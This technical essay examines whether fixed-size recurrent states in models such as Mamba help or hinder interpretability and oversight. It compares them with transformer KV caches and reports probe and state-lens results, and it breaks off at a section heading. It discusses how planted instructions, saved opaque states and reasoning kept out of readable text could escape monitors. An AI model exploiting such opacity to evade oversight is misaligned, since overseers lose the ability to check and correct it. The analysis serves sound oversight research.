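# Whether a fixed-size recurrent state makes language models easier or harder to interpret and oversee

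## Two ways of remembering a text, and the disagreement about which is easier to inspect

A language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text from the pieces that came before. There are two main ways for it to carry information forward from those earlier pieces. Transformers, the design behind most large language models, keep a separate entry for every earlier piece and search the entries at each step. Recurrent models such as Mamba keep a fixed-size array of numbers, called the recurrent state, and update it as each new piece arrives. Researchers disagree about what the recurrent state means for interpretability, which is working out what a network is doing from its internal numbers, and for oversight, which is the wider job of making sure a model in use does what it should. Some regard the state as a natural place to inspect what a model has stored, while others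 think it mixes so much together that inspection becomes harder than in a transformer.

The question matters in practice because companies now build hybrid models, which contain both kinds of layer. Wang and Reid (2026), in *Residual Streams Read, Recurrent States Remember*, cite NVIDIA's Nemotron 3.5 Lightning, which combines Mamba-2 and attention layers, as an example of why interpretability tools need to work on more than transformers. There is little earlier research to build on. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) lists several questions that transformer studies have not addressed, including how recurrent states store and update information and how to trace causes through a series of updates.

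### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A model first splits a text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. The vector then passes through a stack of layers. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe these layers as components that communicate over a shared channel, the residual stream. At a given token position, each layer computes an output from the current vector and adds it to that vector. The vector at any depth is therefore the token's original vector plus the outputs of all the layers so far. After the last layer, a final matrix converts the vector into a score for every entry in the vocabulary, and these scores give the prediction.

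Mamba, like a transformer, has a residual stream. The stream carries information up through the layers at each position, but it does not by itself move information from one token to the next. A model with only this stream would have to predict each token from the single token before it. Both designs therefore need another mechanism to carry information between positions, and they differ in the mechanism they use.

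*Mamba Explained* (Kola Ayonrinde, The Gradient, 2024) uses a standard test in which Shelby and Emma have fun at school, Shelby gives an apple to somebody, and the model must name the recipient. The right answer is Emma, the name that the text has not repeated. At the final "to", the model needs information about both names from many tokens back.

### How a transformer carries the text forward

In a transformer, attention heads do this work, several of them in each attention layer. From the residual stream at every position a head computes a key, a value and a query. The key works roughly as a label and the value as the content filed under it. To process the token at position t, the head takes the dot product of the query there with the key of each token up to and including t, and a function called softmax turns these products into positive weights that sum to one. The weights are the attention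 pattern. The head then forms the weighted sum

rₜ = Σⱼ aₜⱼ vⱼ

where vⱼ is the value at position j and aₜⱼ the weight on it, multiplies the sum by an output matrix and adds the result to the residual stream at position t. In the test sentence, a head at the final "to" might put most of its weight on "Emma" and so bring that name's value directly to the place where the prediction forms.

The attention pattern is unusually easy for a person to inspect because it is a row of numbers, one per token, and anyone can read the tokens. However, Elhage and colleagues show algebraically that which tokens a head draws on is separable from what it reads at those tokens and writes at the destination. A large weight on "Emma" therefore shows that the head read something from that position, but not what it read.

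A transformer stores the keys and values of earlier tokens for reuse, since they stay the same as the text grows. This store, called the KV cache, gains an entry in every attention layer with each new token and discards nothing. In *Mamba*, Gu and Dao (2023) argue that attention is both effective and inefficient because it does not compress the context at all. Each new token takes longer to generate than the last, and the compute needed for training rises with the square of the text's length.

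### How a recurrent layer carries the text forward

A state-space model (SSM) replaces the growing cache with a fixed array s, the recurrent state, which each layer keeps for itself. At token t the layer computes

sₜ = Aₜ sₜ₋₁ + Bₜ xₜ

yₜ = Cₜ sₜ

where xₜ is the layer's input at that token and yₜ its output. A determines how much of the old state survives, B how the new input enters, and C how the layer reads an output from the state. Many versions, including the one that Wang and Reid write down, add a term Dₜ xₜ to the output, which passes the current input straight through without storing it.

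Older state-space models used the same A, B and C for every token, which was a handicap with language. Gu and Dao illustrate this with a task in which the tokens to memorise appear at irregular intervals among filler. A fixed rule cannot keep those tokens and drop the filler. Mamba instead computes B, C and a step size Δ from the current input. A is still a learned constant, but the model multiplies the old state by exp(ΔA), which varies from token to token because Δ does.

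For example, under their discretisation rule, a single cell of the state with A = −1 keeps a share exp(−Δ) of its old content and takes in a share 1 − exp(−Δ) of the new. When Δ = 0.01, the cell keeps about 99% of its old content, so the token barely changes it. It keeps only about 5% when Δ = 3, and the token replaces almost everything. How long something lasts in the state thus depends on the text that follows it, and an inspector cannot work it out just by counting the tokens since it appeared.

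The update only multiplies the old state and adds to it, so it is linear in the state and can be unrolled into a sum over past tokens. Some information also moves between positions outside the state. Paulo, Marshall and Belrose (2024) note in *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?* that each Mamba layer also contains a causal convolution, a small filter that mixes tokens with their recent predecessors before they reach the state.

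Linear attention adapts transformer attention to use a recurrent state, a matrix S. The layer forms a key k and a value v for each token, much as a transformer would, but instead of storing them separately, it adds their product v kᵀ to S. Multiplying S by a query that resembles k then returns something close to v. Retrieval is exact as long as the keys are orthogonal, and a space of d dimensions has room for only d such keys. *Gated Delta Networks* (Yang, Kautz and Hatamizadeh, 2024) explains that stored pairs inevitably collide beyond that number.

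Schlag, Irie and Schmidhuber (2021), in *Linear Transformers Are Secretly Fast Weight Programmers*, answered this capacity limit by replacing plain addition with an update in the style of the delta rule, an error-correcting rule that *Fast weight programming and linear transformers* (2025) traces to Widrow and Hoff in 1960. It reads

Sₜ = Sₜ₋₁(I − βₜ kₜ kₜᵀ) + βₜ vₜ kₜᵀ

where I is the identity matrix and βₜ, between 0 and 1, sets the strength of the write. Multiplying out the bracket shows the erasure: the layer retrieves whatever the state holds under the key kₜ and subtracts a share βₜ of it. The last term puts the same share of the new value in its place. For a key of length one, a lookup under kₜ afterwards returns (1 − βₜ) times the old value plus βₜ times the new. Suppose a text places a meeting in Paris and later moves it to Rome, and the layer happens to form the same key both times.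 Plain addition leaves the two cities summed under that key. The delta rule with βₜ = 1 leaves Rome.

Mamba-2 shrinks the whole state by one factor at each token and then adds the new pair. Yang and colleagues' Gated DeltaNet combines this shrinking with the delta rule, so it can clear the state quickly when the subject changes and still correct a single entry when only that entry is out of date. In all of these variants, every token writes into the same array, and the two camps disagree about whether this makes the state easier or harder to inspect.

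### The case for the state

Ayonrinde defines a state as the set of variables that, together with future inputs, fully determine how a system will behave. In theory, anyone who has the state can ignore the rest of the past, so he concludes that understanding it seems very useful for interpretability as well as for performance. He notes that attention can "teleport" information from one position to another, whereas in Mamba the information has to travel through the hidden state. He demonstrates this on the apple sentence by patching, which means copying internal values from one run of a model into another to see what changes. Information about the name that opens the second clause reaches the final position through the state. This single demonstration, on one sentence pattern in an expository essay, shows where the information travels but not that the route is easier to study than an attention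 head would be. Ayonrinde himself says that understanding communication between tokens becomes "more nuanced" in Mamba.

The argument behind his remark relies on the idea of a bottleneck, a place through which all information of some kind must pass, so that inspecting it could in principle be enough. If information about earlier tokens can reach later ones only through the state (and the short convolution), an overseer knows in advance where to look, and the amount to inspect doesn't grow with the text.

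Paulo and colleagues at the research group EleutherAI proposed a related, testable hypothesis, that the compressed state of recurrent neural networks (RNNs) would make them easier to steer than transformers. Steering means changing a model's behaviour by adding a chosen vector to its internal activations. They use "RNN" for any sequence model that generates text in constant memory and linear time, though they excluded one well-known hybrid because it contains attention. Their hypothesis is plausible because an ordinary steering vector is added to the residual stream at every token during generation, while a change to the state at one token can persist into later ones. But it is narrower than the general claim that a fixed-size state is easier to inspect. Someone can steer a model toward French without knowing how it represents French, and the experiments did not cover circuit-based methods,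 which try to reconstruct a computation step by step.

Adrià Garriga-Alonso, who works on interpreting recurrent networks, made the broadest claim. In a 2025 comment under his post *Alignment will happen by default. What's next?*, he wrote that recurrent architectures are not necessarily worse for interpretability and that, in his opinion, they are easier to interpret than large language models. He added that he was biased, since he was probably the alignment community's foremost advocate of such work. His opinion deserves some weight because he has done the work, but he was speaking of recurrent architectures in general, and experience with one kind of recurrent network may not apply to a Mamba model with billions of parameters.

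### The case against it

In a 2026 forum exchange, one participant made the opposing argument that standard attention is more interpretable than Mamba because the KV cache is already divided by token, whereas a recurrent layer compresses the same sequence into a single heavily superposed matrix. Superposition means storing more items than there are dimensions by giving them overlapping directions. Each item can still be recovered to some degree, but reading one also picks up traces of the others.

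Yang and colleagues, who build these models, describe the same condition. They write that a saturated state encodes a superposition of many pieces of information, and precise retrieval becomes difficult. They were writing about model performance and had no stake in the dispute about interpretability. Interference that hampers the layer's own lookups probably also makes the state harder to read for someone inspecting it with similar lookups, although that person may have better tools than a single query.

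A respondent in the forum exchange replied that keys and values are not bottlenecks in the way the residual stream is, unless one counts the entire cache. A single cache entry may be easy to inspect, but a given fact could be in any of thousands of entries, in any attention layer. The respondent did not claim to know which design is better, and noted that researchers have worked far more on ordinary attention. *Comparing Latent Concept Formation in State Space Models and Transformers* (2026) likewise finds that interpretability research is still concentrated on transformers, even though tools for Mamba exist. Transformers must seem easier to interpret partly because people have spent years studying them.

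The exchange also did not mention that the cache organizes its entries by position, which does not always show where their information came from. A head computes the key and value at position 40 from the residual stream there, and by the middle layers that stream may already contain information that earlier heads moved from position 3. Elhage and colleagues remark that the residual stream often seems to devote part of its space to tokens other than the current one. The cache therefore separates information by token most clearly in the first layer, and an entry's position is a weaker guide to the source of its information in later layers.

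The framework of Elhage and colleagues also creates a difficulty for those who think a fixed-size state is easier to inspect. The residual stream has far fewer dimensions than the layers on either side have neurons, so those layers have to pass information through it in superposition. Elhage and colleagues call such places "bottleneck activations" and expect them to be unusually hard to interpret. They were writing about transformers, but the reasoning applies at least as well to a state that has to hold a whole text. If they are right, compressing the text into one state gives researchers a convenient place to look but makes its contents hard to read. It is unclear how far this holds in practice. *Comparing Latent Concept Formation in State Space Models and Transformers* calls the fixed-size state a "hard informational bottleneck", and treats it as an open question whether the constraint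 changes the kind of concepts a model learns.

### What "interpretable" runs together

Much of this dispute comes from using one word to mean several things. Suppose a model with a recurrent state is working through a long email thread for a user, and an overseer wants to know what information the model is carrying forward.

The overseer may want to know whether the state's contents can be read at all. A decoder applied to the state might produce the word "transfer", or it might produce noise. The bottleneck argument and the worry about superposition are both mainly about this question.

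An overseer can know that the state contains "transfer" without knowing where the word came from. The user may have asked for a bank transfer, or a stranger may have planted the instruction in the ninth email, and these are very different situations for the overseer. This is the strongest argument for the transformer's division by token, because an attention pattern suggests a source even when nobody can say what information the attention head moved. A recurrent state may not indicate a source, even if its contents are readable.

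The overseer also may not be able to rely on the decoder's result. If the decoder finds no mention of a transfer, the state may hold none, or the decoder may have missed it. If it does find one, that mention may have no influence on what the model writes next. Wang and Reid stress in their own experiments that a direction that works for decoding a concept may not work for changing the model's behaviour, and that only testing can tell. Reliance also depends on what other evidence the overseer has. In 2025, Garriga-Alonso replied to someone who conceded that recurrent architectures might make interpretability easier but still worried about them, because many near-term safety plans assume that a model does most of its reasoning in written text that people can monitor, and such an architecture could move that reasoning out of the text.

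## Listing everything a model carries forward

To read what a model has kept from a text, an overseer first needs a list of the places that could hold it. For a purely recurrent model, the list is short. Once the model has processed a given token, its later outputs depend on the earlier text only through the recurrent states of all its layers, the buffers of its short convolutions, and the tokens it receives from then on. The looser version of this bottleneck argument, that "the state" holds the past, omits the buffers and can obscure the fact that each recurrent layer has its own state.

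### Why the list is complete

Let Mₜ stand for all the states and buffers after token t. When the next token wₜ₊₁ arrives, the model looks up its vector. The first layer combines this vector with its own state and buffer, updates both, and adds an output to the residual stream. The second layer does the same with the new residual vector and its own state and buffer, and so on to the top of the stack. No layer ever goes back to the residual stream at an earlier position. The prediction pₜ₊₁ and the updated collection therefore depend only on the old collection and the new token:

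(Mₜ₊₁, pₜ₊₁) = F(Mₜ, wₜ₊₁)

The same reasoning applies to token t + 2 and every token after it. If two different texts left exactly the same M, the model would give the same probabilities to every continuation, so nobody could tell from its later behaviour which text it had read. Ayonrinde's definition of a state in The Gradient therefore fits M as a whole, not the array inside any one layer.

The buffers belong on the list because a convolution that spans four tokens has to keep the last three inputs. *From Markov to Laplace* (2025), a study of how Mamba picks up simple statistical patterns from its context, describes the state update in Mamba-2 as working with this "local memory". Someone who saved only the recurrent states would lose some information about the last few tokens and could not restart the model exactly where it stopped. A position counter is unnecessary. In *Transformers are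 SSMs*, the paper that introduced Mamba-2, Dao and Gu (2024) treat the gradual decay of the state as a replacement for positional embeddings, which many transformers use to mark each token's place in the text.

The tokens a model has yet to process include those it will write itself. If it writes a note and reads it again later, the note carries information forward outside the state, but anyone with the transcript can read it too.

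Engineers already rely on this argument. Dao and Gu split a very long text across several processors. Each processor takes the state from the previous one, works through its stretch of the text and passes the final state on. They also describe how to process unrelated documents as one long sequence. Setting A to zero at the end of a document wipes the state, so nothing in it reaches the next document. By their equations, this does not clear the convolution buffer, so a complete reset would have to clear that too.

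The list shows only where an influence from the past could come from. Much of M may have no effect on the model's later output, because later tokens overwrite it or no layer reads it.

### Why one layer's state is not enough

Each layer can read only its own state. Suppose the layer 5 state holds the name of a sender from early in an email thread. Layer 30 may have no trace of the name until a later token causes layer 5 to read it out into the residual stream, where layer 30 can pick it up. Before then, someone who inspected only layer 30 could wrongly conclude that the model had lost the name. Dao and Gu prove that a chain of two plain linear state-space models is equivalent to a single one whose state is as large as both states combined. The theorem does not carry over directly to Mamba, which has nonlinear steps between its layers, but Mamba's layers also add to one another's storage.

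Wang and Reid tried to recover the words of an 80-word list from the recurrent states, and the number they found depended heavily on how many layers they examined. They used a lens, a map from internal activations to scores over the vocabulary, and counted a word if it reached the top five at any examined layer. For Mamba-1, they recovered 0.3 words on average towards the end of the list with a sparse subset of layers, and 7.5 with 63 layers. For Mamba-2, the count rose from 3.1 to 6.7 when they went from 23 layers to 63. Adding layers can never lower the count, but the size of the increase means that most of the words they found in Mamba-1 did not reach the top five in any of the layers they started with. An apparent trend across generations of Mamba in the early figures disappeared once layer coverage was equal.

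Both models have 64 layers. The lens maps each state to the output of the last layer, so the last layer has no state lens of its own. In Mamba-2, this leaves about 655,000 numbers unexamined.

### How large the state is

A Mamba layer first widens the vector that it takes from the residual stream. Gu and Dao double the width in all their experiments, and Dao and Gu give two as the typical factor for Mamba as well. Wang and Reid list a residual width of 2,560 for both Mamba-1 2.8B and Mamba-2 2.7B, so each layer has 5,120 channels. Every channel then has N numbers of state. Dao and Gu use N = 16 when they want to compare the two designs at equal state size, and they describe Mamba-2 as allowing states eight times as large as Mamba's or larger. Eight times 16 is 128, which is also the upper of the two values, 64 and 128, that they give as their usual choices for Mamba-2. The totals are

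Mamba-1 2.8B: 64 × 5,120 × 16 = 5,242,880

Mamba-2 2.7B: 64 × 5,120 × 128 = 41,943,040

With N = 64, the Mamba-2 figure would be half as large. Convolution buffers that keep three inputs per channel add 983,040 numbers, which is almost a fifth of Mamba-1's state and about 2% of Mamba-2's.

Pythia-2.8B, a transformer from the suite released with *Pythia* (2023), is a convenient comparison because it is about the same size and Gu and Dao trained Mamba on the same data with the same tokenizer. It has 32 layers of width 2,560. Each layer stores a key and a value of that width for every token, so the KV cache grows by 2 × 2,560 × 32 = 163,840 numbers per token.

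| Tokens read | Mamba-1 2.8B state | Mamba-2 2.7B state | Pythia-2.8B cache |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 5.2 million | 41.9 million | 5.2 million |
| 256 | 5.2 million | 41.9 million | 41.9 million |
| 2,048 | 5.2 million | 41.9 million | 335.5 million |

Pythia's cache becomes larger than Mamba-1's state after 32 tokens, about two sentences, and larger than Mamba-2's after 256, a long paragraph. For texts shorter than 256 tokens, someone inspecting Mamba-2 has more numbers to go through than someone inspecting Pythia. Many transformers save memory by letting several query heads share one set of keys and values. If eight heads shared a set, the cache would reach the size of Mamba-2's state only at 2,048 tokens, the length of the texts on which Gu and Dao trained Mamba.

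A fixed-size state can therefore be large, and an overseer can infer little from its size about what is missing. One 16-bit number can identify any of 65,536 tokens, more than these models have in their vocabulary, so Mamba-2's state could in principle store a text of about 42 million tokens. A layer cannot use its state this way, because it writes by adding overlapping patterns and reads by looking them up, but nobody can rule out that the state holds a particular detail by arguing that the detail would not fit. The states may also get larger. Dao and Gu tested models on associative recall, where a model reads pairs of keys and values and must later give the value for a key, and performance improved consistently as they raised N from 16 to 64 and then to 256.

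### What constant size makes easier

A snapshot of the state takes up the same amount of storage at any point in a text. Mamba-2's is about 84 megabytes at two bytes per number. Any two snapshots also have the same shape, so an inspector can subtract one from the other cell by cell, or train a single probe (a small classifier that predicts some property from a model's activations) and apply it at every point in a conversation. A KV cache changes shape with each token, so the same probe would first need a way to summarise a varying number of entries.

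However, the meaning of a cell can change over the course of a text. Mamba-3 rotates the coordinates of its state as the text goes on, so Wang and Reid had to express each state in the frame of the current token before averaging over positions. Otherwise, a difference between two snapshots could reflect the rotation rather than a change in what the state stores.

A transformer's cache only grows, so the final cache contains every earlier one. This makes it easier to keep a record of a whole run, an advantage that doesn't show up when comparing single snapshots. A recurrent layer overwrites its state, and saving Mamba-2's state at every token would take 256 times the storage that Pythia's cache needs per token. Keeping the text and rerunning the model on it when someone needs to check an earlier state takes much less storage.

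The fast algorithms that process a prompt also skip or discard most of the intermediate states. Mamba-1 computes them in the processor's small on-chip memory and never writes them out. Mamba-2 divides the text into chunks, 64 tokens long by default in Dao and Gu's published code, and computes the state only at the boundaries. Within a chunk, it uses an equivalent formula that resembles attention and doesn't need the state at each token. An overseer can therefore save the state every 64 tokens with almost no extra computation, but has to recompute the states in between. This limit applies only to the prompt, because when the model generates text one token at a time, the current state is in memory at every step.

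### Hybrid models

The pure Mamba models in Wang and Reid's study have 1.5 to 2.8 billion parameters. The largest model they examined, NVIDIA's hybrid Nemotron 3.5 Lightning, has 30 billion, of which 3 billion are active per token. They fitted state lenses to 23 of its 52 blocks. The other blocks include attention layers, as well as mixture-of-experts layers that process each position separately and carry nothing forward. An older NVIDIA hybrid for video, Nemotron-Nano-V2 VL, has 6 attention layers and at least 26 Mamba layers, based on the number of layers where Jiang, Deshmukh and colleagues removed tokens in *Stateful Token Reduction for Long-Video Hybrid VLMs* (2026). According to Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 uses Gated DeltaNet layers, the combination of decay and delta rule described earlier. The simple form of the bottleneck argument requires a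 model to have no attention layers.

Dao and Gu's experiments explain why developers mix recurrent and attention layers. They trained 48-layer models with different numbers of attention layers and measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. Mamba-2 alone scored 8.60 and a transformer scored 8.68. A Mamba-2 model with one attention layer scored 8.38, and one with six had the best score, 8.26. At 2.7 billion parameters, a model with 58 Mamba-2 layers and 6 attention layers also did better than either pure design. Dao and Gu hypothesize that the attention layers look up specific earlier tokens, so the model doesn't have to compress everything into its recurrent states.

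If they are right, inspecting the state alone can miss what a model would most need to look up, because a hybrid can leave exact names, figures and the wording of an instruction in its cache. With even one attention layer, the recurrent states are no longer a complete list of what the model carries forward, since at token 5,000 that layer can read the key and value from token 3 directly. An overseer who searches the states for the instruction in the ninth email and finds nothing can't conclude that the model has lost it, because it may still be in the cache. Wang and Reid acknowledge that they did not read Nemotron's cache, and they call their combined readout of the model incomplete.

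The argument still holds if the list also includes every cached key and value, but the list then grows with each token. In Dao and Gu's model with 58 Mamba-2 layers, the recurrent states contain about 38 million numbers if N is 128. If its 6 attention layers store full-width keys and values, as Pythia does, they add 30,720 numbers per token. The cache is larger than the states after about 1,240 tokens and about 80 times larger at 100,000 tokens, although fewer than a tenth of the layers use attention. Some hybrids limit this growth with local attention, which covers only a fixed number of recent tokens. Dao and Gu mention Griffin and RecurrentGemma as examples. The list is bounded again in such models, though a recent cache entry may contain information that earlier layers carried forward from much older tokens.

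An overseer of a hybrid also needs a log of what the software has removed from the cache. Jiang and colleagues at NVIDIA studied ways to speed up video models by dropping tokens that look unimportant. They argue that a dropped token can still influence a hybrid because the recurrent layers have already absorbed it. To test this, they ran a model on a full video and picked out the most important tokens at a certain layer. They then ran it again with only those tokens present from the start, and measured the angle between the tokens' internal vectors at that layer in the two runs. A large angle means that the kept tokens had absorbed a lot of information from the dropped ones. With 256 frames of video and 32 frames' worth of tokens kept, the angle at 41% of the model's depth was 45.2° in the hybrid and 22.2° in a transformer.

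The transformer's 22.2° does not fit well with their description of information as simply dropped there, since attention in the early layers also moves information into the tokens that remain. The two models compared differ in more than their recurrent layers, and an angle does not identify the information carried forward. The hybrid also answered questions about long videos as well with a quarter of its tokens as with all of them, averaging 61.98 against 61.97. That could mean that the state had preserved what mattered, or just that most video frames are redundant. Still, the mechanism follows from the update equations and does not depend on these measurements. If a user asks to delete the ninth email and the software removes its entries from the cache, whatever the recurrent layers took from that email is still in their states. Removing it with certainty requires restoring a snapshot from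 before the email and reprocessing the rest of the thread.

### Saved states

Since M contains everything the model needs from the past, anyone can save it, load it later and continue from the same point. Ayonrinde proposed building libraries of such states. One person could run a model over twenty physics textbooks and a hundred worked questions, then give the resulting state to others, who would load it and ask their own question. He presented this as an idea rather than an existing practice, but the software makes it easy, because the function that Dao and Gu published accepts initial states as an optional input.

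The transcript of such a session starts with the short question, so an overseer reading it can't see the textbooks, even though they affect every answer. A planted instruction from an earlier session could influence this one in the same way. When Redwood Research measures how much computation a model can do without writing anything readable, it distinguishes between memories stored as text and memories stored in an opaque form. If the memories are text, each session starts from something a person can check. If the model reads back opaque memories, the unreadable chain of computation continues from one session into the next.

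Transformers can also reuse a saved KV cache whose text is missing from the log, but a cache reveals much more about that text than a recurrent state does. Its length shows how many tokens went into it. In a standard transformer, the key and value that the first attention layer stores for a token depend only on that token and its position. Someone with the model's weights can compute these entries for the whole vocabulary, compare them with the saved ones, and in most cases recover the text word for word. A recurrent state has no separate entries to compare, and its size is the same however long the text was. Hybrids fall somewhere in between. If a hybrid follows Dao and Gu's advice not to put attention at the start of the stack, the entries in its first attention layer already contain some information from earlier tokens. This prevents an exact match, although a trained decoder might still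 recover many of the words.

The practical remedy is to store every saved state with the text that produced it and the exact version of the model, because an overseer who receives a state without its text has only numbers to examine. An auditor can then run the model over the text and check that the result matches the saved state, apart from small rounding differences. This check takes one pass over the text and would also expose a state that someone had edited afterwards. The software itself accepts any array of the right shape, whether or not it came from a text.

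## Reading what the state holds

An overseer who knows where a model stores information about earlier text still has to work out what that information is. In Mamba-2 2.7B, one layer's state is a list of about 655,000 numbers, and no single number stands for a word or a fact. Researchers interpret these numbers with probes and lenses. A probe tests for one thing chosen in advance, such as whether the text so far has mentioned a bank transfer. A lens scores every word in the vocabulary, so it can reveal a word that nobody thought to look for.

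### Probes

A linear probe multiplies each number in the state by a weight, adds the results and converts the total into a yes or no. To find the weights for the bank-transfer question, a researcher would run the model over thousands of email threads, save the state at the end of each, label every thread, and fit the weights that best separate the two groups. The researcher would then test the probe on threads left out of the fitting.

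A probe can only test for a property that somebody has thought to label. The size of a recurrent state adds a statistical problem, because a linear classifier with more weights than training examples can usually separate those examples under any labelling, even a random one. A linear probe on one layer's state in Mamba-2 has about 655,000 weights, and few labelled datasets have that many examples, so high accuracy on the training examples is almost no evidence that the state represents the labelled property. The residual stream has only 2,560 numbers, which makes it much easier to probe. Paulo and colleagues tried seven linear probing methods on a Mamba model they had trained to answer some questions falsely, and all seven took the residual stream as input.

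### Lenses for the residual stream

The oldest lens needs no training at all. The logit lens takes the residual vector h at some intermediate layer and treats it as if it were the output of the last one:

scores = Norm(h) W

Here Norm is the model's final normalisation, which rescales the vector, and W is its final matrix. The result makes sense only to the extent that the intermediate layer uses the same coordinates as the last layer. The tuned lens corrects for differences by first replacing h with Ah + b, where each layer has its own matrix A and vector b. Researchers fit A and b on unlabelled text so that the decoded prediction matches the model's final prediction as closely as possible.

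Paulo and colleagues fitted tuned lenses to three Mamba models, with 790 million to 2.8 billion parameters, and to RWKV-v4, another recurrent design. As in transformers, the tuned lens predicted the next token better than the logit lens at every layer, and its predictions improved steadily with depth. At Mamba's earliest layers, however, both lenses mostly return the token that the model has just read, because Mamba uses the same matrix to turn tokens into vectors and vectors back into scores. Someone who saw "transfer" in an early layer's output could easily mistake the current input for information remembered from earlier in the text.

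Neither lens can be applied directly to the recurrent state, which has 256 times as many numbers as the residual stream and uses different coordinates. Reading the residual stream instead would miss anything a layer stores in its state but hasn't written to the stream. A tuned lens could in principle be trained for the state, but the training would favour information that helps predict the next token, while an overseer mostly wants to know what the model has stored for later.

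### Deriving the state lens

Wang and Reid built their state lens from the Jacobian lens, which *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* introduced for transformers in 2026. That study looks for the concepts a model is ready to put into words. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) introduces the idea by analogy with the small part of brain activity that people can describe, control and use for deliberate reasoning. The lens uses calculus and does not depend on the analogy.

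Let sₜ be one layer's state after token t, written as a single long column, and let zᵤ be the vector that the last layer leaves in the residual stream at token u. If someone changes the state by a small amount ε, then zᵤ changes by approximately

(∂zᵤ/∂sₜ) ε

The matrix of derivatives in the bracket is a Jacobian. It has a row for each of the 2,560 numbers in zᵤ and a column for each number in the state. The state at token t cannot affect earlier tokens, so the total effect on the model's outputs is the sum over the current and later ones:

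gₜ = Σᵤ ∂zᵤ/∂sₜ, for u ≥ t

This matrix differs from text to text, because what later layers do with a change depends on everything else they are processing. Wang and Reid therefore average it over many positions in many texts to get one fixed matrix J per layer. To read a state s, they compute Js, which has the same shape and coordinates as the last layer's output. They then apply the model's final normalisation and output matrix to Js and take the highest-scoring words as the reading.

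They computed the averages over 1,000 passages of up to 128 tokens from WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles. They left out the first 16 positions and the last one, so a full-length passage contributed 111 positions. The method doesn't require labeled concepts, but its matrices are large. For one layer of Mamba-2, J has 2,560 × 655,360 entries, or about 1.7 billion. The matrices for 63 layers together have about 106 billion entries, almost forty times the number of parameters in the model.

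This kind of reading describes the state by its usual effect on the model's words. If the state contains some trace of "Space Needle", and later layers usually turn that trace into "Seattle", the lens may show "Seattle" even though the layer being read never stored the city itself. This is often more useful than a literal record to an overseer who wants to know what the model is likely to say, but less useful to someone trying to establish exactly what the layer wrote.

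### Two versions of the lens

A state affects later outputs by two routes. The layer reads an output yₜ = Cₜsₜ from it straight away, and the state also carries over, after some decay, into the state at the next token. Let Z stand for the sum of the final-layer vectors. The effect through the immediate output alone is

rₜ = (∂Z/∂yₜ) Cₜ

and the effect through both routes is

gₜ = rₜ + gₜ₊₁ Aₜ₊₁

At the last token of a passage there is no next state, so g equals r there, and Wang and Reid work backwards from that point. Substituting the second equation into itself gives

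gₜ = rₜ + rₜ₊₁Aₜ₊₁ + rₜ₊₂Aₜ₊₂Aₜ₊₁ + …

Each term is what the layer reads out at a later token, multiplied by the share of the old state that remains by then. The calculation is simple because the update is linear in the state and, in a fixed text, a layer's state cannot affect the inputs that the same layer receives later. Averaging g gives the full-path lens, and averaging r gives the readout-only lens. The readout-only lens still includes some delayed effects, because later layers can store yₜ in their own states.

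Of the two versions, the full-path lens gives more weight to content that lasts, which suits the question of what a model carries forward. If a cell keeps a constant share a of its content at each token and always has the same immediate effect r, its full-path effect over a long text adds up to r/(1 − a). A cell that keeps half its content at each token therefore gets a weight of 2r, while one that keeps 99% gets 100r. The passages used to fit the lens limit this advantage, because effects that appear more than about 110 tokens later never enter the average. An instruction that matters only thousands of tokens later, as in the long email thread, is well outside the range on which Wang and Reid fitted the lens.

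### What the lens recovered

Wang and Reid tested the lenses on Mamba-1 2.8B, Mamba-2 2.7B and two versions of Mamba-3 with 1.5 billion parameters each. They used 551 prompts in six families: multi-step reasoning, mapping between languages, order of operations in arithmetic, poetry, association, and typo correction. Each prompt has at least one known intermediate concept, which the model plausibly has to work out on the way and which differs from the final answer. In an arithmetic problem, this could be the result of the first step.

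A lens's score depends on the best rank that the intermediate concept reached at any layer, on a logarithmic scale. A concept that ranks first at some layer scores 1, one whose best rank is tenth scores about 0.5, and one that never ranks above hundredth scores 0. The score does not measure whether the model answered correctly.

As a control, they shuffled the numbers in the state by a fixed rule before applying the lens. The shuffled state contains exactly the same numbers, but each one meets the wrong column of J. If the lens found concepts only because it had 63 layers in which to get lucky, the shuffled version would do about as well. These are the results for Mamba-2, with the full-path lens:

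| Task family | Residual Jacobian lens | Better of logit and tuned lens | State lens | Shuffled state | Residual and state joined | Residual and shuffled state joined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Several steps | 0.475 | 0.441 | 0.557 | 0.021 | 0.679 | 0.431 |
| Languages | 0.362 | 0.449 | 0.615 | 0.056 | 0.647 | 0.312 |
| Order of operations | 0.460 | 0.666 | 0.795 | 0.164 | 0.807 | 0.515 |
| Poetry | 0.029 | 0.049 | 0.101 | 0.049 | 0.114 | 0.092 |
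| Association | 0.058 | 0.036 | 0.237 | 0.022 | 0.231 | 0.117 |
| Typo correction | 0.303 | 0.292 | 0.706 | 0.040 | 0.714 | 0.350 |

The state lens beat the residual Jacobian lens on all six families. On order of operations, the tuned lens reads Mamba-2's residual stream better than the residual Jacobian lens does, which cuts the state lens's lead there from 0.335 to 0.129. The state lens still beats the best residual lens in every row, most clearly on typo correction. Its lead over the shuffled control is large everywhere except poetry, where both scores are so low that the lens is barely usable.

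Since both Jacobian lenses translate into the same final coordinates, their outputs can be added. For the joined column, Wang and Reid scaled each output to length one before adding, and the sum beat both of its parts on five families and fell short only on association, by 0.006. Without the scaling, the sum beat the state lens on only two families. In the last column, joining the residual reading to a shuffled state raised the score above the residual reading alone on four families, and on poetry it accounted for most of the improvement. Part of the benefit must therefore come from something other than the state's contents. The several-steps family gives cleaner evidence that the contents help, because the real state raised the score to 0.679 and the shuffled one lowered it to 0.431.

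The evidence was weaker for the other models. The state lens beat the residual Jacobian lens on five families for Mamba-1 and one Mamba-3 model, and on four for the other Mamba-3 model. These counts use the best version of the state lens for each family, which slightly favours the state, and Wang and Reid do not claim that every difference is statistically significant. The unscaled sum beat the residual lens on six families for Mamba-1 and five for each Mamba-3 model. In these models, an inspector who reads only the residual stream probably misses concepts that the state would reveal.

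The results do not settle whether a recurrent state is easier to read than a transformer's memory. Wang and Reid included Pythia-2.8B as a control, and Mamba-2's state scored higher than Pythia's residual stream on all six families, though only narrowly on order of operations (0.795 against 0.736). But they read only Pythia's residual stream, and a fair comparison would need a similar lens for its KV cache. The two models also differ in ways other than how they store the past.

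### Following one concept through a prompt

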